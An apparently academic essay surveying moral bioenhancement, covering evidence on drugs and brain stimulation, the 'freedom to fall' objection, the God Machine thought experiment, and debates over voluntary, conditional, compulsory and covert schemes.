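Psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin stimulate one type of serotonin receptor and temporarily change how parts of the brain communicate. Streicher and colleagues discuss a proposal by the bioethicist Brian Earp, who thinks that a true moral bioenhancer must improve a person's moral conduct in many situations, rather than just turn one emotion up or down, and must do so without simply making her better at reasoning. He thinks psychedelics might do this when people combine them with a spiritual practice or other discipline. Advocates hope that the drugs can free users from harmful habits of thought and describe effects such as greater patience and compassion.

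Descriptions like these are weak evidence, because people who expect a drug to make them more loving may well report that it did. Streicher and colleagues say that the classic psychedelics are generally regarded as non-addictive and that screening can reduce the risk of bad reactions. But they report growing concern about suggestibility, which could expose users to abuse by therapists or charismatic leaders. A suggestible person may leave a session with the values of whoever ran it. Their planned review covers only voluntary use.

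Studies of brain stimulation have produced many conflicting results. Researchers either pass a weak current through the scalp or apply magnetic pulses, usually over the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, reviewed 48 studies. In one, stimulation made people offer 33.5% more money in the ultimatum game but give less in the dictator game, in which the other player can't reject the offer. The stimulation seems to have made people more careful to avoid punishment, which Persson and Savulescu would not call a moral improvement.

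Reversing the current had the opposite effect, so people gave more when nobody could punish them. But when another team used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in what Darby and Pascual-Leone describe as the same region, people gave less in both games. Results on aggression are no more consistent. One kind of stimulation reduced it in men but not in women, another increased it, and a third had no effect. In most of the studies, researchers tested people during or straight after the stimulation. Darby and Pascual-Leone conclude that stimulation is unlikely to improve behaviour in every situation and may sometimes make it worse.

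Writers on moral bioenhancement also mention propranolol, a heart drug that may reduce unconscious racial bias. Darby and Pascual-Leone list a brain stimulation experiment with a similar result. Either treatment might help a judge like James. But researchers measure this bias with implicit association tests like De Dreu's, and a better score doesn't guarantee fairer sentencing.

Streicher and colleagues raise the possibility that methylphenidate (Ritalin), which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, might count as a moral enhancer for someone whose poor impulse control leads him to hurt people. Healthy people also take it to concentrate, so it could in principle act as both a mild cognitive enhancer and a mild moral one.

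The levodopa result is a reason for caution about methylphenidate, which also raises dopamine. But Crockett and colleagues mention another experiment in which a dopamine drug made people more averse to inequality, so we can't predict one such drug's moral effects from another's. It would still be sensible to test any new cognitive enhancer for its effects on motives, whether or not the buyer has to take anything else.

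### What a compulsory treatment would have to achieve

A compulsory treatment would need much stronger evidence than a voluntary one. Its effect would have to last as long as the extra intelligence does, or at least as long as the person keeps taking the drug. It would have to reduce dangerous motives without removing the resentment or courage that people need to resist wrongdoing.

It would also have to work in dangerous people. A treatment could produce a small average change among students and still not change the one person who wants to release a virus. Finally, it would have to be safe enough for healthy people to take for many years. A depressed patient may accept blunted emotions in exchange for relief from depression, but a healthy buyer would get no such relief and could refuse the treatment only by giving up the intelligence pill too.

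| Treatment | Lasting effect | Specific effect | Effect in dangerous people | Safety as a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin | Not shown; the trust experiments used single doses | No; it may also increase favouritism | Not shown | Lifelong use untested in the trust experiments |
| Citalopram and escitalopram | Mixed; one study found less selfishness after two weeks, another no moral effect after about 26 days | Doubtful; people also accept more unfair offers | Not shown; may not work in people with low empathy | Widely used, but with sexual side effects and possible emotional blunting |
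| Sertraline | Some evidence of less domestic violence | Unknown | Some, in impulsive violent men | Similar concerns to other SSRIs |
| Psychedelics | Hoped for, but the evidence is weak | No; supporters want a broad change | Unknown | Suggestibility and abuse are concerns |
| Brain stimulation | Not shown; most tests came during or straight after stimulation | No; effects vary with the task and the person | Not shown | Could make behaviour worse |
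| Propranolol | Unknown | Possibly, for unconscious racial bias | Unknown | Unsuitable for many people with asthma |
| Methylphenidate | Would probably need continued doses | Doubtful; it also improves concentration | Possible where poor impulse control causes the harm | Moral side effects in healthy people are uncertain |

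## The freedom to fall objection

Suppose a company did develop a treatment that lasted as long as the extra intelligence, worked in dangerous people and left their courage intact. Harris would still object if it acted directly on people's motives, because he thinks it would take away their "freedom to fall", which he considers more important than safety.

### Harris's argument

The phrase comes from *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's poem about Adam and Eve. God foresees that they will eat the forbidden fruit, and says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Adam and Eve were strong enough to resist temptation, but nothing prevented them from giving in, so the fault is theirs. Milton is explaining why a good God would let people do evil, whereas Harris, whose approach to ethics is secular, uses the line to explain why people should want to remain able to do evil.

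His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Virtue requires choosing to do right.
2. Nobody can choose to do right unless she could do wrong instead.
3. A treatment that acts directly on motives takes away much of a person's ability to do wrong.
4. So the treatment takes away virtue, along with a good deal of freedom.
5. That freedom is worth more than the safety people would gain.
6. So people should keep their freedom and do without the treatment.

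Harris needs the claim about the value of freedom because someone could accept the earlier steps of his argument and still think that preventing Ultimate Harm justifies the loss of freedom. Douglas quotes him as saying that freedom is "certainly as precious, perhaps more precious than life".

Harris does not object to a good upbringing, or to education and better reasoning, which he prefers to drugs. Diéguez and Véliz (2017), in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, point out that he later also conceded that moral enhancement would not eliminate freedom entirely, claiming only that it would remove a significant part of it.

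But a good upbringing also makes some wrongs impossible, in a sense. A woman whose parents raised her well may be unable to bring herself to torture anyone. Persson and Savulescu say this is the only sense in which a morally enhanced person could not do wrong. Such a person would act for the same reasons as the most moral people today, and would not be a mindless robot. Diéguez and Véliz add that the homicide rate in Europe has fallen over the centuries, partly because of better schools, laws and living standards. Murder has become a remote possibility for most Europeans, and it would be absurd to think they are less free as a result.

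### The dilemma about determinism

Persson and Savulescu also give a more general argument that moral bioenhancement won't reduce freedom. Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including every human decision. If people can be free even though determinism is true, they say, a treatment that causes people to do right more often leaves them as free as before. If people are free only because earlier causes leave some of their decisions open, that freedom limits what any treatment can do, so no drug could make them do right every time.

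These two cases cover every possibility, since freedom either is or isn't compatible with determinism. The weakness is in what Persson and Savulescu infer from each case.

Compatibilists think that people can be free even if determinism is true. In their view a decision can have causes and still be free, but they needn't think this holds for every kind of cause. Diéguez and Véliz quote the legal philosopher Christoph Bublitz, who points out that some influential compatibilists, notably John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, do not hold people responsible for acting on preferences that someone else manipulated them into having. Compatibilism therefore leaves open whether changing someone's motivations with a drug is more like giving them a good upbringing or more like hypnotizing them.

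The other inference is also doubtful. If people are free only when earlier causes leave a decision open, a powerful drug might reduce their freedom by settling some decisions that used to be open. An anaesthetic, for example, stops a patient from choosing anything at all, whether or not determinism is true. Persson and Savulescu assume instead that freedom would limit the drug's effect.

If people stay free in this sense, no treatment can guarantee that nobody will cause a catastrophe. Harris accuses Persson and Savulescu of changing their position on this. He says that in 2008 they wanted moral enhancement on a scale that would "ensure" that nobody used weapons of mass destruction to cause large-scale harm, but by 2016 they were talking about better motivation, which can't ensure that.

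Better motivation could still be enough. In the earlier model with ten million capable people, a treatment that made each of them a hundred times less dangerous would cut the yearly risk from 63% to 1%. The average person was already almost certain never to kill millions, so he would lose only a tiny chance of doing it. The few people who seriously want to kill millions would lose much more, but their freedom to do so is the hardest to defend.

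Harris's own view of free will makes his argument harder to defend. Persson and Savulescu quote him as saying that some version of compatibilism is probably right. They suggest that a compatibilist can take "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had decided to. By that test, a woman whom a drug has made kinder can still do wrong. She doesn't decide to poison her neighbour, but nothing would stop her if she did. Someone could take away her ability to do wrong in this sense only by preventing her from acting on her decision.

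### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson imagined such an obstacle in the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture, rape or a similarly grave wrong, and it makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because its inventors think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents a greater evil.

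They admit that the machine removes some freedom. It goes further than the criminal law, which forbids murder but leaves people able to commit it. They think this is justified because the freedom to commit atrocities is worth very little compared with the suffering of the victims. They also deny that the machine is moral enhancement, since it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do right. They don't expect anyone to build it. They use it as a thought experiment to find out whether people have a good reason for disliking the idea.

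The machine never interferes with most people, because they never come close to deciding on murder. Persson and Savulescu think that these people act freely and deserve full credit for behaving well. They rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black, who wants Smith dead, is secretly ready to manipulate Jones if Jones hesitates, but Jones never does. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems entirely responsible for it. If he is, people can be responsible for what they do without being able to do otherwise. Persson and Savulescu apply this to good acts as well as bad ones. If they are right, Harris is wrong to think that choosing to do right requires the ability to do wrong.

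Harris compares the situation to John Locke's example of a man who is in a room without knowing that the door is locked. The man stays because he wants to talk to someone there, but Locke says he is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that he still stays freely. If he could have checked the door but didn't bother because he wanted to stay anyway, it would be odd if the lock made any difference to whether he stayed freely.

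Harris gives other examples of options that matter even to people who never use them. In one, a government secretly cancels a woman's passport, and she never tries to travel. In another, a seriously ill man hoards painkillers so that he can end his life if he needs to. The God Machine replaces them with sugar pills, and he dies of his illness without finding out. Harris thinks both people have lost something important, and most people would probably agree.

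The two sides are discussing different things. Frankfurt's case is good evidence that a person can be responsible for what she does without having an alternative, while Harris's cases show that losing an alternative can be bad even for someone who would never have chosen it. But the alternatives in Harris's cases, travel and control over one's own death, are worth having. Diéguez and Véliz imagine a shopper, Jane, who buys chocolate in a shop that sells 99 things. She would be no freer if the shop also sold rat poison, which she doesn't need. Without the poison, a man who wanted to kill his wife with it would lose an option he wanted, but other people would have an excellent reason to keep it from him.

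Harris also complains that nobody could learn from moral mistakes under the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that some lessons aren't worth the harm they require. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes parents abusing their small daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil if it takes such suffering. Similarly, Douglas says that someone who sees a murder about to happen should stop it, even though this restricts the murderer's freedom to do evil.

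Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, and the Parity Principle*, tries to strengthen Harris's explanation of why this freedom matters so much. Pugh reads Harris as holding a view like Aristotle's, that a good human life consists of acting virtuously, not just having a good character. Acting, on this view, means making a difference to the world. The God Machine would prevent every murder whatever anyone decided, so nobody's self-restraint would affect whether murders happened. Even people who never want to hurt anyone would therefore lose part of what makes a life go well.

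Pugh doubts that this succeeds. Perhaps a person is responsible as long as it is up to her whether she refrains from murder or has to be stopped by the machine. Murder and torture also deprive their victims of the chance to live well, so the machine might protect more good lives than it spoiled. Since the machine prevents only the gravest wrongs, people could still make a difference by being honest, generous or brave.

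Harris's worry about who would control the machine is harder to answer. He thinks it would have to think for itself, and might reach conclusions its designers never intended. It might decide, for example, that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and make all future children blind and incapable of such pleasure. Persson and Savulescu reply that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine. But some acts, such as killing innocent people, would stay permanently on the forbidden list, and others on the permitted list. If assembly members were about to change either list, the machine would intervene in their minds too. This would protect people from a bad assembly, but also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in the permanent lists.

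### Acting for one's own reasons

Critics often illustrate the objection with Alex, the violent young narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Doctors give Alex aversion therapy that makes him sick whenever he starts to form a violent intention. The prison chaplain protests that Alex can no longer choose.

Pugh agrees with the philosopher John McMillan that the chaplain is wrong. Alex can still choose violence but is too sick to carry it out. His motives may be as bad as ever, so he has not undergone moral enhancement as Douglas defines it. He is like the man who behaves well only because he fears prison, and Persson and Savulescu can reject his treatment as readily as Harris can.

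Pugh then imagines a revised treatment that changes Alex's feelings so that he never decides to attack anyone. This is much closer to what Persson and Savulescu want. Alex now has better motives and nothing stops him from acting on them, but one might still doubt that those motives are his own.

Harris concentrates on this doubt in his later writings. Diéguez and Véliz quote him as objecting that drugs "bypass reasoning" and act directly on people's attitudes. If an argument makes someone less hostile to foreigners, she can examine the argument and change her mind again, whereas a drug changes how she feels without giving her an argument to examine.

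Persson and Savulescu reply that sympathy is always a response to something, such as another person's pain. Enhancing it means making people feel more sympathy when they have a reason to. A drug that made people less aware of suffering could not do this, so Persson and Savulescu think moral enhancement depends on good judgement and does not replace it.

Douglas distinguishes drugs that add a desire from drugs that remove an obstacle. A drug that gave a man a powerful urge to donate to charity might well restrict his freedom. But James, the biased judge, already believes he should treat defendants equally. A drug that reduced his bias would make it easier for him to do so, and it is hard to see how that would make him less free.

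Diéguez and Véliz cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of part of the prefrontal cortex reduced the bias that 60 Dutch students showed in responding to Moroccan names. The researchers didn't give the students any arguments, but suggested that the current helped the students override unwanted reactions. Diéguez and Véliz admit that one study can't refute Harris, and brain stimulation has produced inconsistent results.

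They also argue that moral enhancement could give people more options. A woman in a bitter conflict may think she has to either leave town or kill her enemy. With less hatred and fear, she might become unable to kill him but realise she could make amends or talk him round. This is plausible, but no experiment has shown that citalopram or any other candidate drug helps people find such solutions.

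Whether a person's motives are her own may also depend on how she acquired them. Of two equally kind women, one might have been kind since childhood, while the other became kind last week because somebody secretly gave her a drug. Persson and Savulescu argue that women are, on average, more altruistic and less aggressive than men by nature, and no less free. This suggests that kind motives don't make people unfree, but it doesn't show that people may be given such motives without their consent.

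Neither woman chose the source of her kindness, but the second already had a settled outlook, which somebody else overrode. She has also had no time to decide whether she accepts her new feelings. Diéguez and Véliz, following Fischer and Ravizza, think that people are not free immediately after such manipulation, because they need time to reflect on their new motives. If the lack of time is the whole problem, it may fade over the years. The problem would not arise in the same way for motives that somebody fixed before birth, since there would be no earlier outlook to override.

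Reflection may not be enough, however, because the drug could have changed the values the woman uses to judge what happened to her, so her later approval may be another of its effects. Pugh discusses theories on which brainwashed people are not free even if they don't mind how they got their desires. Even on those theories, a desire can be a person's own if she validly consented to the treatment that produced it. Valid consent beforehand is therefore better evidence that a desire is her own than her later approval is.

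Someone can also have a legitimate complaint without having lost her free will. Bublitz imagines that a stranger spikes your drink with something that makes it slightly harder to concentrate. You would still be responsible for what you did that evening, but the stranger would have interfered with what Bublitz calls your freedom of mind. Diéguez and Véliz reply that nobody's mind is completely free from outside interference, but that doesn't justify what the stranger did.

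### Living under someone else's power

Sparrow thinks the dilemma about determinism misses the point, because freedom is partly a relation between people. Drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he contrasts moral education with drugs. A teacher who tells a child to share has to be able to explain why, and the child may change the teacher's mind with a better argument. Someone who uses a drug to alter another person's motives doesn't have to give that person reasons they could dispute, and treats them as an object. Sparrow thinks this difference would matter even if the teacher and the drug produced the same change in the brain.

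He also uses an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave has a kind master who could thwart any of his plans but happens never to do so. Most people would say that the slave is not free, because he depends on his master's goodwill. Sparrow argues that people living under the God Machine would be in the same position even if it never intervened in their lives, because it could use the techniques that prevent murder to control any other motive. Persson and Savulescu think that the machine would take away only the ability to commit grave wrongs, whereas Sparrow thinks it would take away freedom altogether.

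Persson and Savulescu reject the comparison with slavery. They say that laws also restrict people, yet the citizens of a decent state are not slaves. But citizens can vote against a law, challenge it in court or, if it is bad enough, break it. Nobody could break the God Machine's rules, and even a unanimous assembly could not change the permanent lists. Persson and Savulescu invented those lists to make the machine safer, but the lists also strengthen Sparrow's objection.

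Persson and Savulescu find it odd that billions of people accept a God who can read every mind and yet dislike the God Machine. Sparrow's argument suggests that this is because believers think God is perfectly good and cannot be corrupted, while nobody could be sure of that about a machine or its builders.

The objection applies less clearly to drugs. A single dose with a known and permanent effect gives the manufacturer no further power over the person who takes it. An implant that somebody else can adjust is much more like the God Machine, and a drug that people need for life gives power to its supplier. Engineers and regulators could therefore remove part of the problem by choosing treatments that nobody can alter later, but somebody would still have decided what other people's motives should be.

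Sparrow thinks a technology for reliably changing motives would probably be easier to use to make people docile than to make them act for the right reasons. He would trust a government with it only in a society with strong democratic institutions and well-educated citizens who respect one another's rights, and he suspects such a society wouldn't need it. His suspicion may be too optimistic, since even an excellent democracy could contain a few people who want to release a virus.

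He makes an exception for people who treat themselves. At worst, he says, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, and people have a right to do that within limits. His objection therefore doesn't apply to James. Whether it applies to a buyer who must accept a moral enhancer to get the intelligence pill depends on how free that buyer is to refuse.

Hauskeller tries to explain why this kind of independence matters more than preventing serious harm. According to Pugh, Hauskeller argues that engineering people to behave well turns them into a means to the end of morality. He also borrows Habermas's fear that people might stop seeing themselves as free and morally equal, and so lose something that morality depends on. This fear is partly a prediction about how people would think of one another, and it may be wrong.

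### Pink cells and the parity principle

People already influence one another's behaviour in many ways that involve no reasoning. The philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle holds that we should judge treatments that act on the brain by the same standard as these ordinary influences. Under this principle, only the benefits and drawbacks matter, whether the influence is a drug or a change in someone's surroundings.

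Douglas gives two examples of ordinary influences. A man who keeps cheating on his partners avoids the bars where he is most tempted. Another man, who feels too little sympathy for the global poor, sets his television to show pictures of poverty too briefly for him to consciously see. Both change their feelings without correcting any mistaken belief, and it is doubtful that either does anything wrong. Harris replies that they chose these methods for reasons they understand. Pugh points out that a person could choose a drug in the same way.

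Other people sometimes choose such influences for us. A naval prison once painted its holding cells Baker–Miller pink after studies suggested that the shade made people less aggressive, and Pugh reports that violent confrontations fell. Whether or not the paint was responsible, the navy was trying to change the prisoners' feelings without getting their agreement or giving them reasons. Few people would regard this as a grave attack on the prisoners' freedom.

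Pugh uses the pink cells to pose a dilemma for Harris and his allies. They have to show that moral bioenhancement violates a freedom valuable enough to outweigh the prevention of serious harm. But if any influence that bypasses reasoning violates that freedom, painting the cells violated it too, and the more valuable the freedom is, the worse the painting was. Pugh thinks the usual version of Harris's argument gives the freedom too little value to outweigh preventing serious harm, while Hauskeller's argument and the Aristotelian version give it so much value that painting the cells pink would be a serious wrong.

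As one way out, Bublitz and the lawyer Reinhard Merkel have suggested that people have most control over influences they can perceive. A prisoner can see that the walls are pink and perhaps discount the effect, but he can't do that with a drug in his food. The difference is real, but it would also count against Douglas's television if somebody else had set it up.

A simpler answer is that violations of freedom come in degrees. Pink walls might affect a prisoner while he is in the cell, but a drug could change how someone feels in every situation for the rest of her life. The parity principle allows for this, because an effect that is long-lasting and hard to reverse is a greater harm. Critics can then object strongly to the drug without condemning the pink walls. But they have to treat the loss of freedom as a harm that a large enough reduction in risk could outweigh, and Harris wanted it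 to be more than that.

### Which freedom is worth protecting

The freedom to fall could mean the ability to do wrong, acting for one's own reasons, or independence from other people's power. The table shows how far a person keeps each of these in five of the cases.

| Case | Able to do grave wrong | Acts for own reasons | Independent of others' power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good upbringing | Yes, if she decided to | Yes | Yes, once she has grown up |
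| A drug that James chooses to reduce his bias | Yes | Yes, perhaps more than before | Yes, if nobody else controls later doses |
| A drug that someone secretly gave her | Yes | Doubtful, at least until she has had time to reflect | No |
| Alex's aversion therapy | No, because he becomes too sick | No, when only sickness stops him | No |
| The God Machine, if it never intervenes | No | Yes | No |

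The ability to do wrong is the least convincing of the three. Drugs mostly leave it intact, Frankfurt's case suggests that responsibility doesn't depend on it, and almost everyone accepts that the police should prevent murders.

Acting for one's own reasons matters much more, but it is a standard for judging particular treatments, not an objection to all of them. It rules out a drug that fills someone with an urge she doesn't understand, but not James's drug.

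The freedom to fall objection holds up best against the replies when it is based on independence from other people's power. A slave with a kind master lacks this independence even if he is content and behaves perfectly, so neither better motives nor good results can make up for its absence. This argument doesn't count against people who choose to improve themselves, but it is a serious objection to giving anyone unchecked power to impose motives on others.

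The same objection applies to cognitive enhancement. If a few people became far more intelligent than everyone else, they might be able to thwart other people's plans whenever they liked. If they were made kinder, they would be better masters, but everyone else would still depend on their goodwill. Pettit's example therefore suggests that people with such abilities need outside limits on their power as well as good motives.

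## Ways to impose the condition

Sparrow's objection to power over other people's motives has great force against a government that treats everybody but little against someone who treats herself, so much depends on how the condition would work in practice. Writers on moral bioenhancement have defended four schemes. The mildest encourages treatment by making it available, while the other three require it.

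| Scheme | Who receives moral enhancement | Who decides | What happens to someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Anyone who wants it | Each person | Nothing; she can still buy the intelligence pill |
| Entry requirement | Anyone who wants the intelligence pill, and other volunteers | The buyer, on terms that a regulator sets | She cannot buy the pill |
| Compulsory and open | Everyone | The state | She faces a fine, exclusion or prison |
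| Compulsory and secret | Everyone, without knowing it | A small group of administrators | Nobody knows there is anything to refuse |

### Leaving it to volunteers

The Belgrade bioethicist Vojin Rakić is the main defender of the voluntary scheme. In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), he doubts, like Persson and Savulescu, that cognitive enhancement would cure weakness of will, but he rejects compulsion. As *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explains, he thinks a state that forced moral enhancement on its citizens might take away their collective capacity for morality, and that this would itself be a form of Ultimate Harm.

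Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, add a political argument. Preventing catastrophes seems to require strong surveillance and coordination, because an illegal biology laboratory is easy to hide and move. Both measures reduce freedom, and new technology could make a future totalitarian state more stable than any in the past. They propose voluntary moral enhancement as a way to avoid both extinction and tyranny, because they expect it to make people think further ahead and respect one another's liberty.

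The claim that compulsion is itself Ultimate Harm goes too far. People who had lost some of their freedom could still have lives worth living and might win it back. The worry about a stable tyranny is stronger, since a regime that controlled its subjects' motives might never fall.

Rakić also argued that people could freely choose moral enhancement, so freedom need not limit how well it works. Persson and Savulescu replied, using one half of their dilemma about determinism, that if earlier causes don't determine our choices, no treatment can be fully effective, even for a volunteer. This reply rules out only treatments that never fail. A volunteer for a fairly effective drug could still freely limit his later choices, like a man who gives his car keys to a friend before he starts drinking.

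A better objection to the voluntary scheme is that the people who most need to change wouldn't volunteer. Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, says we should worry most about those who have no interest in becoming better. In the earlier model, a few dangerous refusers can keep the risk high even if nearly everyone else accepts treatment. Volunteers might still help indirectly, by supporting the stronger institutions that Bostrom has in mind, but the scheme would let a would-be mass murderer buy the intelligence pill without changing his motives.

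### Making it the price of the intelligence pill

Gordon and Ragonese try to reach more people without forcing anyone. Their scheme has two stages. In the first, only researchers who are trying to develop moral enhancement may receive cognitive enhancement, under close regulation. They would work on drugs, brain–computer interfaces, or AI systems that help people reason about moral questions. The second stage begins only if this research produces a safe and effective moral enhancement. Anyone could then have it, and the government would encourage people to take it, but only those who had already accepted it could receive cognitive enhancement.

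Gordon and Ragonese oppose compulsory moral enhancement because they think that imposing any medical treatment violates a person's control over her own body. They see the intelligence pill as an incentive, so someone with no interest in becoming kinder might accept moral enhancement to get ahead at work. This is an advantage over the voluntary scheme, since the drug would change a person's motives even if she took it for selfish reasons.

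Gordon and Ragonese answer four objections. The first is that some of the researchers may be wicked. The first researchers would receive cognitive enhancement before any moral enhancement exists, which Persson and Savulescu warned against. Gordon and Ragonese reply that a small, carefully chosen group is very unlikely to include anyone who wants to destroy humanity. If one person in a million wants this, a random group of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including one. They would also use psychological profiling to screen candidates for deeply disturbing traits, but not for ordinary moral flaws, and would let psychologists choose the measures.

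Given the numbers, mass murder seems unlikely, although the group would not be random, since a malicious person has good reason to apply. Ordinary flaws are a bigger problem than Gordon and Ragonese acknowledge. These researchers would decide which treatment millions of people must take, and one who owned shares in the manufacturer could do great harm by exaggerating the treatment's benefits.

Another objection is that cognitive enhancement might leak from the laboratories to the public. Gordon and Ragonese admit this risk but think giving up on moral enhancement would be riskier. That depends on whether the research succeeds. If it fails, the second stage never begins, the public never gets the pill legally, and any leak is the only lasting result.

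The third objection is that scientific discoveries come from teams, so making individuals more intelligent may achieve little. They reply that people with better memory and attention do their own part of a project better and are also better at working with colleagues and checking their results. This is a good answer, and it fits Proto and colleagues' finding that groups of more intelligent players learned to cooperate more.

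The last objection concerns inequality. Bostrom and his colleague Rebecca Roache warn that a cognitively enhanced elite could gain great power. Sparrow adds that ranking people as morally better or worse conflicts with the idea that they are equals, and that morally enhanced people might come to dominate politics. Gordon and Ragonese reply that their first stage limits cognitive enhancement to a minority, that the second is open to all volunteers, and that any remaining inequality matters less than the risk of extinction. But limiting enhancement to a minority could create such an elite. The first stage is safer only if it is short, or if the researchers have little power outside their laboratories.

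### Whether the buyer's consent is free

Someone who buys a cognitive enhancement on the condition that her motives also be changed agrees to the change, but she may feel she has little choice. Philosophers commonly distinguish threats from offers by whether refusing leaves a person worse off than before, as it does for a mugger's victim. The first person to turn down the enhancement keeps her job and all her abilities, so for her the condition is part of an offer.

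Refusing the condition gets harder as more people accept it. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes how enhancement by some people puts pressure on the rest, who may have to follow just to keep their standard of living. Some would call this a soft form of coercion. Suppose half of all accountants have taken the pill and finish a week's work in two days. Nobody has threatened an accountant who objects to the moral enhancer, but she may lose the career she already had if she refuses it.

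The same work also describes the danger that, once enhancement becomes normal, a government may feel free to make it a legal duty. An entry requirement could then turn into a compulsory scheme without anyone having planned it.

A regulator could partly protect the buyer's freedom by forbidding employers to ask whether applicants have taken the pill and by keeping essential services open to people who haven't. Consent matters less when someone seeks unusual power over others. Pilots must pass medical checks to fly passengers, and few people think this violates their freedom, since nobody has a right to be a pilot. An entry requirement is therefore easier to justify for staff at a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses than for accountants.

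However, free consent would not make the scheme effective. The scheme would treat only people who want the pill, and treating only them barely reduced the risk in the earlier model.

### Compulsory and open

In their 2008 article, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water supply, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. According to Rakić and Ćirković, Persson and Savulescu neither recommend nor reject compulsion in their later writings.

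In *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem*, Glannon (2018) explains why letting people choose might fail even if most of them wanted a safer world. A collective action problem arises when everyone would benefit if enough people did their part, but each person does better by leaving it to the others. In the earlier model, with ten million capable people, a drug that makes one of them 90% less dangerous lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe by about one in 30 million. The person who takes it bears all of the side effects and gets almost none of the benefit, so even a mild headache might deter him.

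Compulsion removes this temptation, but Glannon points out that it restricts individual freedom and leaves other problems unsolved. The drug would have to work in much the same way in most people's brains. Testing it first would require many healthy people to join clinical trials, which might expose them to unreasonable risk for no medical benefit.

Glannon says that a majority would have to cooperate, which is too optimistic for catastrophes that one person can cause. A fishery can survive a few cheats if most boats respect the quota, but a single person with a pathogen can do catastrophic harm even if everyone else cooperates. An open programme would therefore have to catch nearly everyone determined to avoid it.

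A compulsory programme would also give people who want to evade it plenty of warning. Crutchfield expects some people to claim religious or personal exemptions, some to believe false rumours about side effects, and some to miss their appointments. The state would then have to tax those who don't comply, exclude them from parts of public life or, in severe cases, imprison them. These penalties would fall mostly on conscientious objectors, who refuse openly, because a terrorist would more likely bribe a nurse for a false certificate.

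Critics also doubt that forced treatment would achieve its aim. Specker and colleagues quote William Simkulet, who thinks making someone do what a virtuous person would freely do is "moral compulsion" and not enhancement. Darby and Pascual-Leone object that making treatment obligatory assumes one treatment can improve every moral decision, which contradicts their findings on brain stimulation.

This second objection is especially serious for a universal programme. If a drug turns out to make volunteers too submissive, people who haven't taken it can notice and object, but if everyone has taken it, there may be nobody inclined to do so.

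### Compulsory and secret

Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. He assumes that the treatment is safe, effective and necessary to prevent Ultimate Harm. He says that a treatment that protects the whole population is a matter of public health, and that public health ethics allows more restrictions on liberty than ordinary medicine does. For example, a hospital may isolate a patient with a dangerous infection, but not a patient with an equally serious disease that cannot spread.

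Crutchfield imagines giving children the treatment along with their vaccinations, without telling them or their parents and without recording it in their medical records. Administrators could also deliver it through the water supply or the ventilation in public buildings. Isolated people whom none of these methods reach would escape treatment, but he thinks they are also unlikely to have access to dangerous technology.

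Crutchfield then compares secret and open programmes using values common in public health ethics. He argues that a secret programme would reach more people and so prevent more harm. It would need no fines or prisons, and the rich could not buy their way out. People who dislike the idea would not suffer from knowing about it. He concedes that an open programme does better on transparency and solidarity, and perhaps on trust, but he thinks these matter less than utility, liberty, equality and fairness.

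He even argues that secrecy is better for autonomy, which he defines as being able to govern oneself by one's own desires and values. This requires freedom from outside manipulation and desires that are authentically one's own. He says secret and open programmes manipulate people equally, but that someone who knows a drug gave her a new desire will struggle to accept it as her own, while someone who doesn't know will accept it easily.

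In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, Zambrano (2019) disputes both parts of the argument. He argues that a public health measure may restrict liberty only if the harm is specific and identifiable, the way it would come about is identifiable, and direct evidence shows that it is imminent or would be without the measure. Whooping cough meets all three conditions, but Ultimate Harm meets none of them because it could come from almost anything at almost any time.

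In *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, Crutchfield accepts that Ultimate Harm fails Zambrano's conditions but argues that they are too strict. They would forbid taxes on tobacco, whose harms are varied and may take decades to appear. They would also forbid quarantining someone with a new disease until doctors had discovered how it spreads. These are good counterexamples, but both policies are much milder than Crutchfield's proposal. Smokers know about the tax and can vote against it, and a quarantine is temporary. A government surely needs better evidence to alter everyone's motives in secret than to tax tobacco.

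On autonomy, Zambrano argues that people who know about the treatment can examine their new desires and then embrace or reject them. Crutchfield answers that if they could simply reject the desires, the treatment would not work. Zambrano also imagines an evil genius who secretly gives people immoral desires, which they accept as their own. Crutchfield agrees that those desires would be authentic by his standard. He argues that everything in our minds has outside causes, as when a shopper sees a display of watermelons and craves one.

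Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, replies that by the same standard successful brainwashing produces authentic desires, which is very hard to believe. He also doubts Zambrano's argument, because people may be no more able to reject a deep moral commitment than to reject the colour of their eyes. He argues that people who know about a programme can refuse to take part. They may go to prison for refusing, but they can decide for themselves whether to take that risk. He also denies that secrecy leaves people freer, since a restriction still applies to someone who doesn't know about it.

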